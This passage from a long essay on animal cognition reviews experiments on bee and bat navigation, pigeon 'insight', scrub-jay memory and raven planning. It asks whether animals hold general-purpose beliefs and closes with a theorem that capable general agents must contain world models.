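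But 19 of the 24 clock-shifted bees reached the hive after giving up on their initial course, compared with 11 of the 13 bees with normal clocks. The rest of the trip took the clock-shifted bees an average of 154 seconds, compared with 140 for the others. Cheeseman and colleagues also released bees where they could see a row of bushes they knew from trips to the feeder. Both groups then headed roughly the right way from the start, and 10 of 12 clock-shifted bees and 7 of 8 others got home.

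The samples were small. In the open field, the data favoured no difference in success by about 3.5 to 1 over a hypothesis that allowed a difference of any size, but by only 1.05 to 1 over one that allowed a drop of at most 20 percentage points. The clock shift may therefore have hindered the bees a little. A small effect would still not fit the theory of sun-based directions, which predicts that many of the bees would get thoroughly lost.

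Navigating by terrain doesn't require a map either. In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) argued that insects can remember how the scenery looked when they were facing the right way, then turn until their view best matches that memory. This needs no compass, so a wrong clock would not matter. Using a three-dimensional reconstruction of the site, blurred to a bee's resolution, they compared the view from the feeder with views from two release points. At both points, the views matched best when the simulated bee was facing roughly towards the hive.

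Cheung and colleagues also suggested that the anaesthetic might simply have erased the bees' memory of the course they were on. In one experiment, the direction that Cheeseman and colleagues predicted for a clock-shifted bee was also the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 clock-shifted bees in the open field flew towards the feeder first. If the anaesthetic did erase that memory, the bees' first flights don't show that their compass was wrong, and the test of stored directions is also in doubt.

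The objection about views is strong for the bees released near the bushes, because the reconstruction used those release points. It has less direct support for the bees released in the open field. Cheeseman and colleagues had chosen that site so that nothing on the skyline rose more than 2 degrees above the horizon, which is about the limit of what a bee can see. Those bees could still have matched patterns on the ground, such as patches of clover. In *Reply to Cheung et al*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) maintained that a map was the best interpretation. "Proves" in their original title was too strong, since they had not tested the theory about views.

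Later work has narrowed the gap between the two sides. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that walking bumblebees can store several learned directions and distances in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. An animal that could also add and subtract them could work out any of the 90 journeys without a separate map. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), Menzel now describes the bee's memory as a network of remembered aerial pictures linked to compass directions, which is closer to his critics' view than a street map is. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) shows that a simple method based on what bees do when they first leave the hive can guide small flying robots that can't carry the computers needed for detailed maps.

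A creature could store facts separately from goals without having a map. In Cruse and Wehner's model, a separate motivation network helps determine which landmark memories are active, so the model has something like a division between belief-like and desire-like states. And a creature with an excellent map might use it only to find food and get home.

### A feeder in the middle of a lake

The dance adds to this evidence because a bee that follows one learns about a place before visiting it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, caught bees that had just followed a dance and released them far from the hive. The bees first flew roughly in the danced direction, but their searches then shifted towards the food's actual location. If they had learned only a direction and distance from the dance, they should have searched where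 that flight ended. They had apparently learned a location too, which counts against the view that the dance merely triggers one flight. However, they still used the location only to look for the food.

The finding about bees and water that Millikan mentions comes from Gould, who had made a bolder claim about the dance. He trained one group of bees to visit a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake and another to visit one on the shore, the same distance from the hive. When he made the sugar in both feeders much stronger, both groups danced. Carruthers reports that none of the bees that watched the dances flew out to the boat. More of them did as Gould moved the boat towards the far shore, so they were not just unwilling to cross water. Gould concluded that a bee compares the danced location with its map and ignores the dance if the map shows water there.

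If he was right, bees can check one representation against another before acting on either, which Millikan thinks they cannot do. To reject the dance, a bee would have to register some conflict between food being at a place and open water being there. It might do this without negation in Millikan's full sense, for example through a learned rule that there is never nectar on water, but it would still be comparing the two representations.

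Gould's claim has not held up well. A 2008 study by Margaret Wray and colleagues states in its title that honeybees do not reject dances for "implausible" locations. Counting bees at a boat is also a flawed test, because a bee may believe the dance, fly out over the lake and fail to find the boat, since open water has few scents or landmarks to guide it. The count would not distinguish that bee from one that had never left. Until someone resolves the conflict in Gould's favour, his experiment is poor evidence that bees check dances against what they know.

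### Whether Carruthers's bees have beliefs

Carruthers argues that bees have beliefs and desires. His standard is fairly demanding, since it requires that beliefs and desires really be distinct, have parts, and interact in ways that depend on those parts. It isn't enough that we can usefully describe the bee as wanting nectar.

He argues that bees are more likely to have some systems that produce information and others that produce goals, with any goal able to combine with any information, than to have a separate mechanism for each activity. They would need at least five separate mechanisms, for scouting, returning to the hive, deciding to dance, going back to a food source and following a dance, and all five would have to repeat much the same demanding calculations of distance and direction.

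He then gives an example in which one belief guides two actions. Suppose a bee believes there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. It flies 200 metres north if it is at the hive and wants nectar, and 200 metres south if it is at the nectar and wants to be at the hive.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a bee doesn't need to use a belief about nectar to get home. Bees keep a running record of how far they have flown and in which directions, which is enough to take them home from any flower, including one found by accident. Carruthers concedes in a footnote that, on one general statement of the rule, the trip home would need an extra premise that the hive is 200 metres south of the nectar. The argument about duplicated calculations also doesn't rule out the possibility that five mechanisms share one system for calculating distance and direction, but each uses the result for only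 one activity.

Carruthers has better evidence from how bees make decisions. Bees don't dance for a rich source of nectar if it is too far away, and bees that watch a dance ignore it if the distance it indicates is too great. So both the contents of a place and its distance must affect the decision. But a bee could do this by combining sweetness and distance into a single score and acting when the score is high enough. This requires some integration, but much less than being able to combine any fact with any goal.

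Bees' system for representing locations serves several needs. They dance to indicate the locations of not only nectar but also pollen, water, tree sap and possible nest sites. When a swarm needs a new home, some bees search for cavities and assess their size, dampness, draughts and the direction of the entrance. For *Scouts behave as streakers in honeybee swarms*, researchers used dances to identify bees that had found a natural nest site, and tracked some of them with radar.

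Bees may not use any single piece of information for more than one purpose. A bee that looks for a nest site and then dances about it is using the information for the purpose it was collected for. Carruthers suggests a case that would be more impressive, in which a bee that finds its nectar nearly gone flies directly to a nearby place where it once found pollen, because the hive needs pollen. But he says only that bees might do this, and the pollen site would still be serving the same need as before. A clearer test would be whether bees use a fact learned on one kind of errand for another, for example whether a bee whose swarm needs a home goes back to inspect a hollow tree it passed while collecting nectar.

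*Navigation outside of the box* describes bees that remember a feeder they have visited and another they know only from a dance. They take shortcuts between feeders and the hive, and how likely they are to do so depends on the effort involved. This behavior is flexible, but all of it serves feeding and getting home.

Carruthers also considers whether bees can recombine their ideas freely enough to have beliefs. A bee probably never represents one possible nest site as being 200 metres north of another. He replies that this is only because bees have no interest in such facts, just as people have no interest in whether mountains are harder to eat than rocks. Bees could therefore lack such thoughts and still have beliefs with parts, and they might still meet his own weak constraint. But we know that people can have the thought about mountains because they have it when a philosopher mentions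 it. Nobody has found a way to prompt the thought about nest sites in a bee, so its apparent absence is not evidence for or against bees being able to have it.

### Fruit bats in the wild

Egyptian fruit bats provide stronger evidence for a map. Two teams published tracking studies of wild bats in *Science* in 2020. Sivan Toledo and colleagues followed 172 bats over four years and found that they rarely searched at random. Most flights were long, straight trips to particular trees, often by shortcuts. The team used simulations and analyses of the flight paths to argue against explanations that did not involve a map.

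A shortcut may look new only because nobody saw the animal practise it. Lee Harten and colleagues tracked young bats from their first flights outdoors, so they had a record of where each bat had been and could tell that some of the shortcuts were really new.

But field studies can't control what a bat sees, and a bat high above open country may be able to steer by a distant hill or the lights of a town. *Navigating space and the developing mind* (2025) argues more generally that shortcuts do not strictly prove that an animal has a cognitive map. *Spaceborne and UAV-LiDAR reveal hammer-headed bat preference for intermediate canopy height* (2025) notes that the bats took their shortcuts in areas with fairly open vegetation, and that spatial memory may be less useful in dense forest. According to *Wild cognition*, researchers who followed chacma baboons and bearded capuchin monkeys for hundreds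 of days found that both relied instead on networks of familiar routes.

A more recent experiment tested how bats use their knowledge of a place that is currently useless to them. Some of the trees they visit bear fruit at unpredictable times. Lourie, Shamay and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre*, smeared bats with fruit and put them in a roost, so that the others could learn from the smell that this fruit was available. They concluded that bats with a good memory for the trees don't need to follow a better-informed bat to them. A bat can remember a tree that has no fruit and go there once it smells the fruit on another bat. But it had probably eaten from such trees before, and it was still looking for fruit.

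### Paying for news

Exploration gives animals information that might be useful later, but some experiments offer them information they can't use. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave monkeys a choice between two targets before delivering either a large or a small drink of water. One target produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other produced an uninformative symbol. The drink came a few seconds later, and neither the choice nor the information could change it. The monkeys still strongly preferred the target that showed which drink was coming.

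Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin reported in 2015 that monkeys regularly accepted less water in exchange for seeing the result of a gamble early. The monkeys chose between gambles that differed in how much water they could win and in whether they would see the result early.

This looks like a desire for knowledge for its own sake. But the monkeys may have made the sacrifice because they enjoyed looking forward to a large drink when a symbol signalled one. A 2010 experiment with pigeons by Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall makes this explanation more plausible. The pigeons could choose an option that led to food only 20 per cent of the time, with a coloured light that immediately showed whether food was coming, or one that led to food 50 per cent of the time, with lights that gave no such information. They came to prefer the first option, though it gave them less than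 half as much food. The light that always came before food had probably become so attractive that the pigeons neglected how rarely it appeared, and few people would say they chose it because they value truth.

The monkeys may also have an inherited drive for information. In the wild, early signs of what is coming are usually useful, so evolution could have favoured animals that seek them without working out what they are for. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that some of the dopamine cells in the monkeys' brains that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information. This fits the idea that the monkeys' brains treat information as a kind of reward.

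Such a drive would be special-purpose in the sense that it serves to get information, but the information itself need not be special-purpose. Ines could have read the shop's sign out of idle curiosity and still used what she learned for all her errands. The drive explains why an animal learns something, but how general that knowledge is depends on what the animal can do with it afterwards. The monkey experiments provide little evidence about this, because the experimenters deliberately made the information useless and it expired within seconds.

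The same distinction applies to bees. *An 'instinct for learning'* reviews the looping flights that bees and wasps make around the nest to learn what it looks like. Carruthers cites a study from 2000 in which bees that had never foraged more than a few metres from the nest found their way home from much farther away. They had learned the area before they needed that knowledge, through an inherited routine whose function was probably to get them home.

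### How much of Millikan's limit survives

Animals can learn without rewarded practice, at least if the reward has to be something like food. Rats learn mazes without it, and young bees learn the area around the nest before they have any use for that knowledge. Millikan could answer that finding one's way and returning safely are successes too, so these animals are still testing what they learn through action. That would protect her claim that their unicepts are practical but also weaken it, because nearly anything an animal perceives while moving around would count as tested by practice.

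Her 2025 suggestion that animals may have only know-how is harder to maintain. Spence and Lippitt's rats could run down both arms of the maze equally well, so their know-how can't explain why the hungry ones went left. They had to know what was at the end of each arm. She could describe this as perceiving a path to food and a path to water, each with its own use. But the rats wanted neither food nor water when they learned the paths, and a memory that is kept until a need arises and then helps select an action already functions much like a belief. Wang and colleagues' bees also seem to know a location and not just a flight, since they looked for food where it was instead of where the danced course would have taken them.

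These findings don't affect Millikan's claims about negation. Only Gould's lake experiment might have shown an animal rejecting a report because it conflicted with what the animal knew, and that result is the most doubtful. The findings also don't show an animal collecting facts as remote from its needs as the date of Napoleon's exile. Rats, bees and bats store facts about places they can reach, and experimenters have mostly seen them use those facts to find food, water or home. An animal could pass all of these tests with a small set of inherited needs and a good memory for where to satisfy them.

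## Experiments on combining facts and providing for future needs

### Apples and predators

A hypothetical primate shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. Papineau's *Human Minds* gives a reason to think the animal might not know enough to work out that it should shake a tree, though it seems to.

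Suppose an animal's knowledge consists of two dispositions. When it is hungry and sees an apple tree, it shakes the tree, and when it is threatened and has an apple to hand, it throws the apple. Papineau accepts that these dispositions represent the facts that shaking produces apples and that thrown apples repel predators. But only hunger triggers the shaking, so the animal won't shake a tree to get an apple to throw at a predator. It would need a third disposition, to shake trees when threatened, and it could acquire that only if its ancestors had survived by doing so or it had done so successfully itself.

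Papineau was looking for something that separates human reasoning from that of other animals. This case led him to his first hypothesis, that perhaps no other animal will use a means to an end unless it or its ancestors have already achieved that end by that means in the same circumstances.

Ordinary association between stimuli lets nearly all animals do something like combining two facts. A hungry dog approaches food it sees. If a bell has often rung just before food arrived, the dog will also approach when it hears the bell alone, even if approaching at the sound of a bell has never brought it or its ancestors food. The dog has in effect combined "the bell means food" with "approaching food leads to eating".

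The dog only uses a familiar means in response to a new signal, so Papineau tried a narrower hypothesis, that an animal can use an action to get a result only if it has experienced the action leading to that result in some circumstances. Dickinson and Dawson's rats are a counterexample. While hungry, they had learned to pull a chain for sugar water. Once they had also tasted sugar water while thirsty, they pulled the chain when they were thirsty, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst.

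Dickinson took this as evidence that rats manipulate sentence-like representations. Papineau agrees that the rats make an inference but thinks they need only two dispositions to make it. On his account, the rats came to want sugar water for itself because it relieved their hunger, and they learned to pull the chain when they wanted it. Drinking it while thirsty then taught them to want it when thirsty too. Thirst now makes them want sugar water, and that makes them pull the chain.

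In a footnote, Papineau applies the same idea to the primate. If hunger has given it a desire to have apples to hand, and predators also trigger that desire, it will shake the tree when a predator comes. With three ways of getting apples and four uses for them, the animal needs seven links to and from the desire for apples instead of twelve direct ones, which gives it much of the economy of separate beliefs and desires. But it can connect facts only through things it already wants, and it has to acquire each of those desires separately.

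Papineau's last hypothesis was that only humans learn what an action achieves by watching someone else do it. He tells a second-hand story about monkeys in Puerto Rico whose trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire until they burst. The monkeys ate the flesh but didn't put coconuts in the fire themselves. When one monkey somehow learned to do it, the others still didn't copy it. The story fits his account, because a reward strengthens what the animal was doing at the time, and the monkeys had only been sitting and watching.

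Experiments on Japanese quail also refuted this hypothesis. In 1998, Akins and Zentall let quail watch another quail peck or step on a treadle. The observers copied the action only if they had also seen it earn food. In 2001, Dorrance and Zentall found that the observers also had to be hungry while they watched. Being hungry later, when they could use the treadle, was not enough. Papineau considers several explanations, including that a hungry quail gets faint satisfaction from seeing another one eat, and that a quail with no appetite pays less attention. Either way, the quail did not learn how to get food while they had no use for it, whereas Spence and Lippitt's rats did learn where food was in the Y-shaped maze under that condition.

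Papineau had no further hypothesis, but he still thinks that learning from observation was a crucial step in evolution. He also seems right that an animal can represent two facts without being able to draw the obvious conclusion from them, so an animal that fails to combine two facts may still represent each of them.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

Around the time of the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees and left a wooden crate on the floor. After all six had jumped for the banana and failed to reach it, one of them paced about for several minutes, then suddenly pushed the crate towards the banana, climbed up and took it. Köhler called this insight. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) set pigeons the same problem. They used pigeons because the birds don't normally push boxes or climb on them,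 so the experimenters could control everything the birds knew about pushing and climbing.

The experimenters taught each pigeon to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they moved around the edge of the chamber. Separately, they taught it to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above. They also left it alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at the banana. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and the green spot was gone. The first three birds stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Each took less than two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but it had been working under bright filming lights, and it solved the problem within four minutes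 once the experimenters turned them down.

The other seven pigeons had different training:

| Training | Pigeons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot, climbing and pecking, but still inclined to jump and fly at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew at first, then solved it in about 7 minutes |
| Pecking the banana, but no climbing | 2 | Failed, even with the box under the banana |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
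| Climbing and pecking, with pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Pushed aimlessly, though one reached the right place after more than 14 minutes |

The training therefore explains where each part of the solution came from. Epstein and colleagues also tried to explain the order of the parts without assuming that the bird represents the whole plan. In their account, a bird that has learned not to jump at the banana soon turns to the box, and facing the box prompts it to push. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the scene in which it learned to climb, so it climbs.

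Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that this account doesn't explain why birds that had learned to push towards a green spot now pushed towards a banana. Some pigeons that had learned to push the box but not to peck the banana ignored the banana in the test. They pushed the box towards it only after they had learned to peck it. So the banana had to matter to the bird before the bird would push the box towards it. Epstein (1985), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, later trained a pigeon in climbing, pushing and pecking separately. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, then added a door that the bird had to open to reach the box, and that bird also solved the problem quickly.

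Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, asked whether the birds understood what the box was for. They first replicated the original result with two pigeons, although one spent its first 20-minute test pushing the box around the arena, often close to the banana, without climbing on it. It succeeded after further training in which pushing was rewarded only when the target was present. Cook and Fowler then trained two birds to move two blue boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and metal prongs on top that kept a pigeon from standing on it. When both boxes were present, one bird moved them about equally. The other reached the banana in all three of its tests, but in the second it pushed the useless box 302 centimetres and the useful one only 183. When only the flat box was present, it reached the banana in 24 seconds.

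The second bird could see the difference between the boxes, since it learned within a session to move only one of them for food. But the pigeons had practiced climbing on other boxes. To choose correctly, they would have had to see that a funnel makes a box no good for standing on, which nobody had taught them. Their failure suggests that when they pushed a box, they did not intend to stand on it. It is weaker evidence that pigeons can't combine two facts they already know.

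The original solution was new, because the birds had never been rewarded for pushing the box towards the banana. It meets the requirement for a new combination, at least of actions. But each action could have prompted the next without the birds combining any beliefs, and they had only one goal throughout.

### What a scrub-jay remembers

Western scrub-jays, members of the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. They eat recently buried insect larvae, but larvae rot, so a bird that remembers only where it hid them will waste a lot of trips. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether jays also remember what they hid and how long ago.

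The scrub jays in Clayton and Dickinson's experiment preferred wax worms to peanuts. One group first learned that buried worms go bad. Each bird then hid one food in one half of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other half. When it got the tray back four hours after that, the worms had been buried for either 4 hours and were fresh, or 124 hours and were rotten. In the final tests, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not see or smell where the food had been. Four-fifths of the birds in this group searched the worm side first when the worms should have been fresh, and all of them searched the peanut side first when the worms should have been rotten.

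A second group always found fresh worms, because the experimenters replaced the old ones. These birds all went to the worm side first after both intervals, so the first group had not simply forgotten where its older worms were. The experiment started with 23 jays in three groups, but six birds failed to store both foods in the tests, which left only five in the group that had learned that worms rot.

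Several later results strengthen the finding. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes a further experiment that ruled out the possibility that jays avoided old worms by avoiding the half of the tray that seemed less familiar. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) present a previously unpublished study that replicated the original result and addressed other explanations of it. The replication is reassuring because the original experiment was small, though Clayton worked on both. *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) reports similar evidence from magpies and black-capped chickadees, which also store food.

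Researchers call this memory "episodic-like" because people remember episodes in their lives partly by what happened, where and when. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024), the usual criteria also require that the animal combine the three kinds of information in one representation, and that it store them in a way that doesn't determine how it will use them. The last criterion is close to the definition of a general-purpose state, but the 1998 experiment does little to test it, because the jays used their memories only to look for food.

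Other experiments come closer. *Why might animals remember?* (2024) reports that jays revise their expectations about a hidden food when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed at an unexpected rate. To do this, a bird has to apply a new fact about, say, worms to an old memory of where it hid some. It therefore combines things learned on separate occasions, much as in the test in which Ines reads that the shop now shuts at five. Jays can also learn to look for worms after a long interval but not a short one, which an inherited rule that old worms are bad could not produce.

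### Searching for the food it wants

In 1999, Clayton and Dickinson tested the jays' memory after changing what they wanted, as in outcome devaluation. Each jay hid peanuts in one tray and dog kibble in another. Just before it got the trays back, it ate one of the two foods in powdered form, which it could not store. The jays then searched more in the tray where they had put the other food, although the experimenters had emptied both.

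An association could explain this. The sight of a tray might remind the bird of peanuts, and a bird that wanted peanuts might be drawn to that tray without expecting to find anything. So Clayton and Dickinson designed a second experiment in which association and expectation would lead the bird to different trays. A jay hid three peanuts in one side of each of two trays and three pieces of kibble in the other side of each. In the afternoon, it took back the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second. It then ate powdered kibble, so that it should have wanted peanuts more. (Other birds ate powdered peanuts instead.)

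| | First tray | Second tray |
|---|---|---|
| Times the jay had handled a peanut there | 6 | 3 |
| Peanuts it should have expected to find | 0 | 3 |

The jays preferred the second tray, and they mostly searched the side where the peanuts should still have been. A jay that followed the stronger association would have searched the first tray.

This is better evidence of practical inference than most devaluation experiments provide. The rats in those experiments had pressed their levers many times, whereas each jay had to use what it remembered from that day about particular trays. It combined where it had put the food, which food it was, whether it had already taken it back and which food it now wanted. But a system that combines only these four things could have evolved. A bird that lives off thousands of hidden seeds needs to keep track of what is left, and a system could update a list of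 stores and rank them by what the bird wants to eat, but be unable to use the list for anything else.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the skill is specialised. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* (2011), chimpanzees, which don't store food, went by location instead of tracking what was where and when. If the ability to combine facts were general, it would be odd for jays to have it and chimpanzees to lack it. However, the chimpanzees may have failed because they weren't interested or because the task didn't suit them.

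Jays use their memories for one other purpose, protecting their food. They remember which bird was watching when they hid something, according to *Why might animals remember?*. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The prospective cognition of food caching and recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, report that jays take precautions against theft when another bird has seen them. This adds another kind of fact and another kind of action, but the purpose is still to eat the food later.

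### Storing food for a different appetite

Storing food benefits the future, but a bird can do it without thinking about the future. Scrub-jays will even store stones when they have no suitable food. What they store also depends on what they want at the time, since a jay that has just eaten peanuts stores fewer of them. Experience has some effect too. Clayton and colleagues found that jays store less of a food if it has usually been spoiled or stolen by the time they come back. The delay between storing the food and coming back was too long for the loss to act as a direct punishment for storing it. But finding a spoiled peanut might remind a jay of hiding it and discourage the bird from hiding more.

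Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued in 1997 that only humans can imagine a situation beyond the immediate future. To test this, an experimenter needs to separate what an animal wants now from what it will want later. Suppose a jay is full of peanuts in the morning, when it hides food, but will be full of kibble by the time it gets that food back. If it acts on its present appetite, it will hide kibble, but if it can provide for its later appetite, it should hide peanuts, even though it doesn't want any now.

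Correia, Dickinson and Clayton reported in 2007 that scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivation. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food they would later want more. This is a serious objection, because a bird planning for its later appetite should have had that preference. In 2012, Lucy Cheke and Clayton reported that Eurasian jays can overcome their current desires and plan for two different future needs.

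Even a clear preference would need careful interpretation. A jay that repeats the routine may learn that hiding peanuts in the morning turns out well, so the first round is the most informative. Peanuts and kibble also both relieve hunger. A jay that stored the right one would show that it can act against its present appetite, which is remarkable, but it would show this only in storing food, which its ancestors evolved a strong drive to do. Nobody has reported a jay storing an inedible object because it will need it later for something other than feeding.

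### Apes and ravens that keep tools

Experiments with tools avoid this problem, because ravens don't use tools to get food in the wild and neither apes nor ravens store food in trays. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested orangutans and bonobos in 2006. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind 2018) describes the procedure in detail. The apes first learned to get a reward by pushing a tube into an apparatus or using a hook to pull in a bottle. In the test, they could see but not reach the apparatus, and they chose between the right tool and three useless objects. They then had to leave the room. An hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, they returned and could use whatever they had taken with them. Each experiment had 12 or 16 trials. The apes took the right tool more often than the 25% expected by chance.

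Mulcahy and Call also tested whether the apes were just repeating something that had been rewarded. In a final experiment, new apes could earn the reward by bringing the tool back, but they had nothing to use it on. They brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the earlier experiments had taken the tool because they foresaw using it. Lind replies that the two situations also differ in how easily an ape could learn from them. An ape that uses a hook gets its reward at once, while an ape that merely carries one gets a reward long after picking it up, with no obvious connection between the hook and the reward.

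Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar study with ravens in 2017. It used only five birds, all hand-reared, according to Why Evolution Is True's *do ravens plan for the future* (2017). The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus that released food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They then chose between the useful object and three useless ones, and had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use their choice. In some trials they could instead take a less attractive piece of food immediately. They usually chose the stone or cap, and by the last two experiments they almost never made a mistake. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly. In a later reply to critics, they defined this as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition.

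Lind built a model to find out whether associative learning could produce the same choices. The model stores a value for each action, such as taking the stone, and a learned value for each situation, such as standing at the apparatus. After every step, it moves the value of the action a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

change in v = 0.2 × (u + w − v)

Here v is the stored value of the action, and u and w are the inborn and learned values of the next situation. Lind set the inborn value of the good food at 6, of the lesser food at 2 and of everything else at 0. At first, taking the stone leads only to an apparatus with no value. But using the stone there produces food, so the apparatus gains value, and some of that value passes back to taking the stone. The table shows what happens if every trial ends in food, leaving out the small penalty that Lind gives each action.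 The last column is for a simpler model that doesn't store values for situations.

| Trials so far | Value of taking the stone | Value in the simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 35 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The real ravens had at least 8 practice trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. After 8 trials, the value of taking the stone is higher than the lesser food's value of 2, and under Lind's rule for choosing, the simulated raven would take the stone about three times as often as the food. After 35 trials, it would take the stone about fifty times as often. The simulated raven is only choosing the option with the higher value, even though it appears to show self-control. The wait makes no difference because these values are long-term memories, just as a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket doesn't forget how overnight.

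Lind's simulations followed the main pattern of the results in both studies, including the ravens' better performance and their dip in the first experiment that offered the lesser food. They fell short of the real ravens' success with the stone, which Lind attributes to the birds' long experience with people and objects. Because the simulated animals can't imagine the future, the fit shows that the experiments can't be used to distinguish associative learning from planning. It doesn't show that ravens learn by association, and Lind claims only that this can't be ruled out. The animals also kept earning food for correct choices during the tests, so they could learn as they went along. Lind recommends tests without rewards.

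The experiment has a simpler limitation as a test of general-purpose states. The ravens had practised the whole sequence of taking the stone, using it and eating. The experiment inserted a gap into this sequence but did not require them to combine it with anything else or to use the stone for a new goal. An animal could plan 17 hours ahead using a single-purpose memory, and an animal unable to wait five minutes could still be very good at recombining facts.

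Lind and Vinken, in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior*, contrast the view that associative learning underlies all animal learning with the view that evolution has added special processes for special problems. A specialised memory could be the simpler explanation of the jay results, and Lind says his model cannot yet account for food storing. General-purpose learning could instead explain the raven results, but the ravens would then still lack general-purpose beliefs.

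### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could give Papineau's problem to a real monkey. While hungry, the monkey would learn that pulling a certain rope delivers apples. On other days, when supplied with apples, it would learn that throwing one at a panel switches off an unpleasant noise. It would never have pulled a rope to stop a noise before the test. In the test, the noise would start when the monkey was full and had no apples in its cage. The monkey could pull the apple rope or any of three others that normally deliver different objects, but none would deliver anything during the test.

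The other objects would need to have earned the monkey as much as the apples had. Lind's model, as it stands, has no separate motivational states, so it would then not favor the apple rope when the noise started. A single correct choice among four options could easily be luck. But if the experimenter repeated the test with five new combinations of ropes, objects and needs, a monkey that guessed would get all five right only about once in a thousand attempts. Testing the monkey with noise, company or warmth as well as food would also make it harder to attribute its success to a system that evolved for feeding.

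A monkey could still pass by Papineau's route, if the noise made it want apples and wanting apples made it pull the rope. That would already be a fairly general use of what it knew about the rope. To test whether it could do more, the experimenter could first use other objects to teach the monkey that soft things don't work the panel, then let it discover that the rope now delivers only soft, overripe apples. A monkey with a single desire for apples would pull the rope both when it was hungry and when it heard the noise. A monkey that could combine the new fact with each of its goals would still pull the rope when it was hungry, but not when it heard the noise.

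## Tests of whether AI models reuse what they learn

Researchers can choose everything an AI model learns from, give it thousands of goals in an afternoon, and change one stored fact to see what else changes, none of which they can do with a monkey. They can also sometimes prove what must be true of any system, animal or machine, that succeeds at enough goals.

### What success at many goals implies

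In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that a machine could behave intelligently without an internal model of the world, because it could keep checking the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this idea by proving that an agent must contain a world model if it does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. A world model is a representation of how an environment is laid out or how it changes, good enough to predict the results of actions.

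The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations. The agent always knows which one it is in and can get from any one to any other. It has at least two actions, and the chance that an action has a given result never changes.
- A goal is a list of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then filling the kettle, or a choice between several such lists.
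- For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The method uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. The robot has to press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A capable robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. If it presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, the door must open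 about 70% of the time.

Each estimate can be wrong by at most:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here p is the true probability. The table shows the largest possible error when p is 0.5. In that case no estimate can be off by more than 0.5, so a larger bound is uninformative.

| Steps in the longest goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible | Agent at least 10% as successful |
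|---|---|---|
| 2 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 11 | 0.24 | No useful limit |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore contain an accurate model if its goals take enough steps. It can still misjudge how likely rare events are, because a small error is large compared with a tiny probability.

The theorem doesn't cover a system that succeeds at only a few goals, because its choices may never depend on most of the facts about its environment. A robot that always carries parcels down the same corridor can do this perfectly with a fixed list of moves, which would be the same whether a side door always opened or never did. But the length and kind of the goals matter more than their number. The proof needs only n well-chosen either-or goals, whereas Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve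 with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

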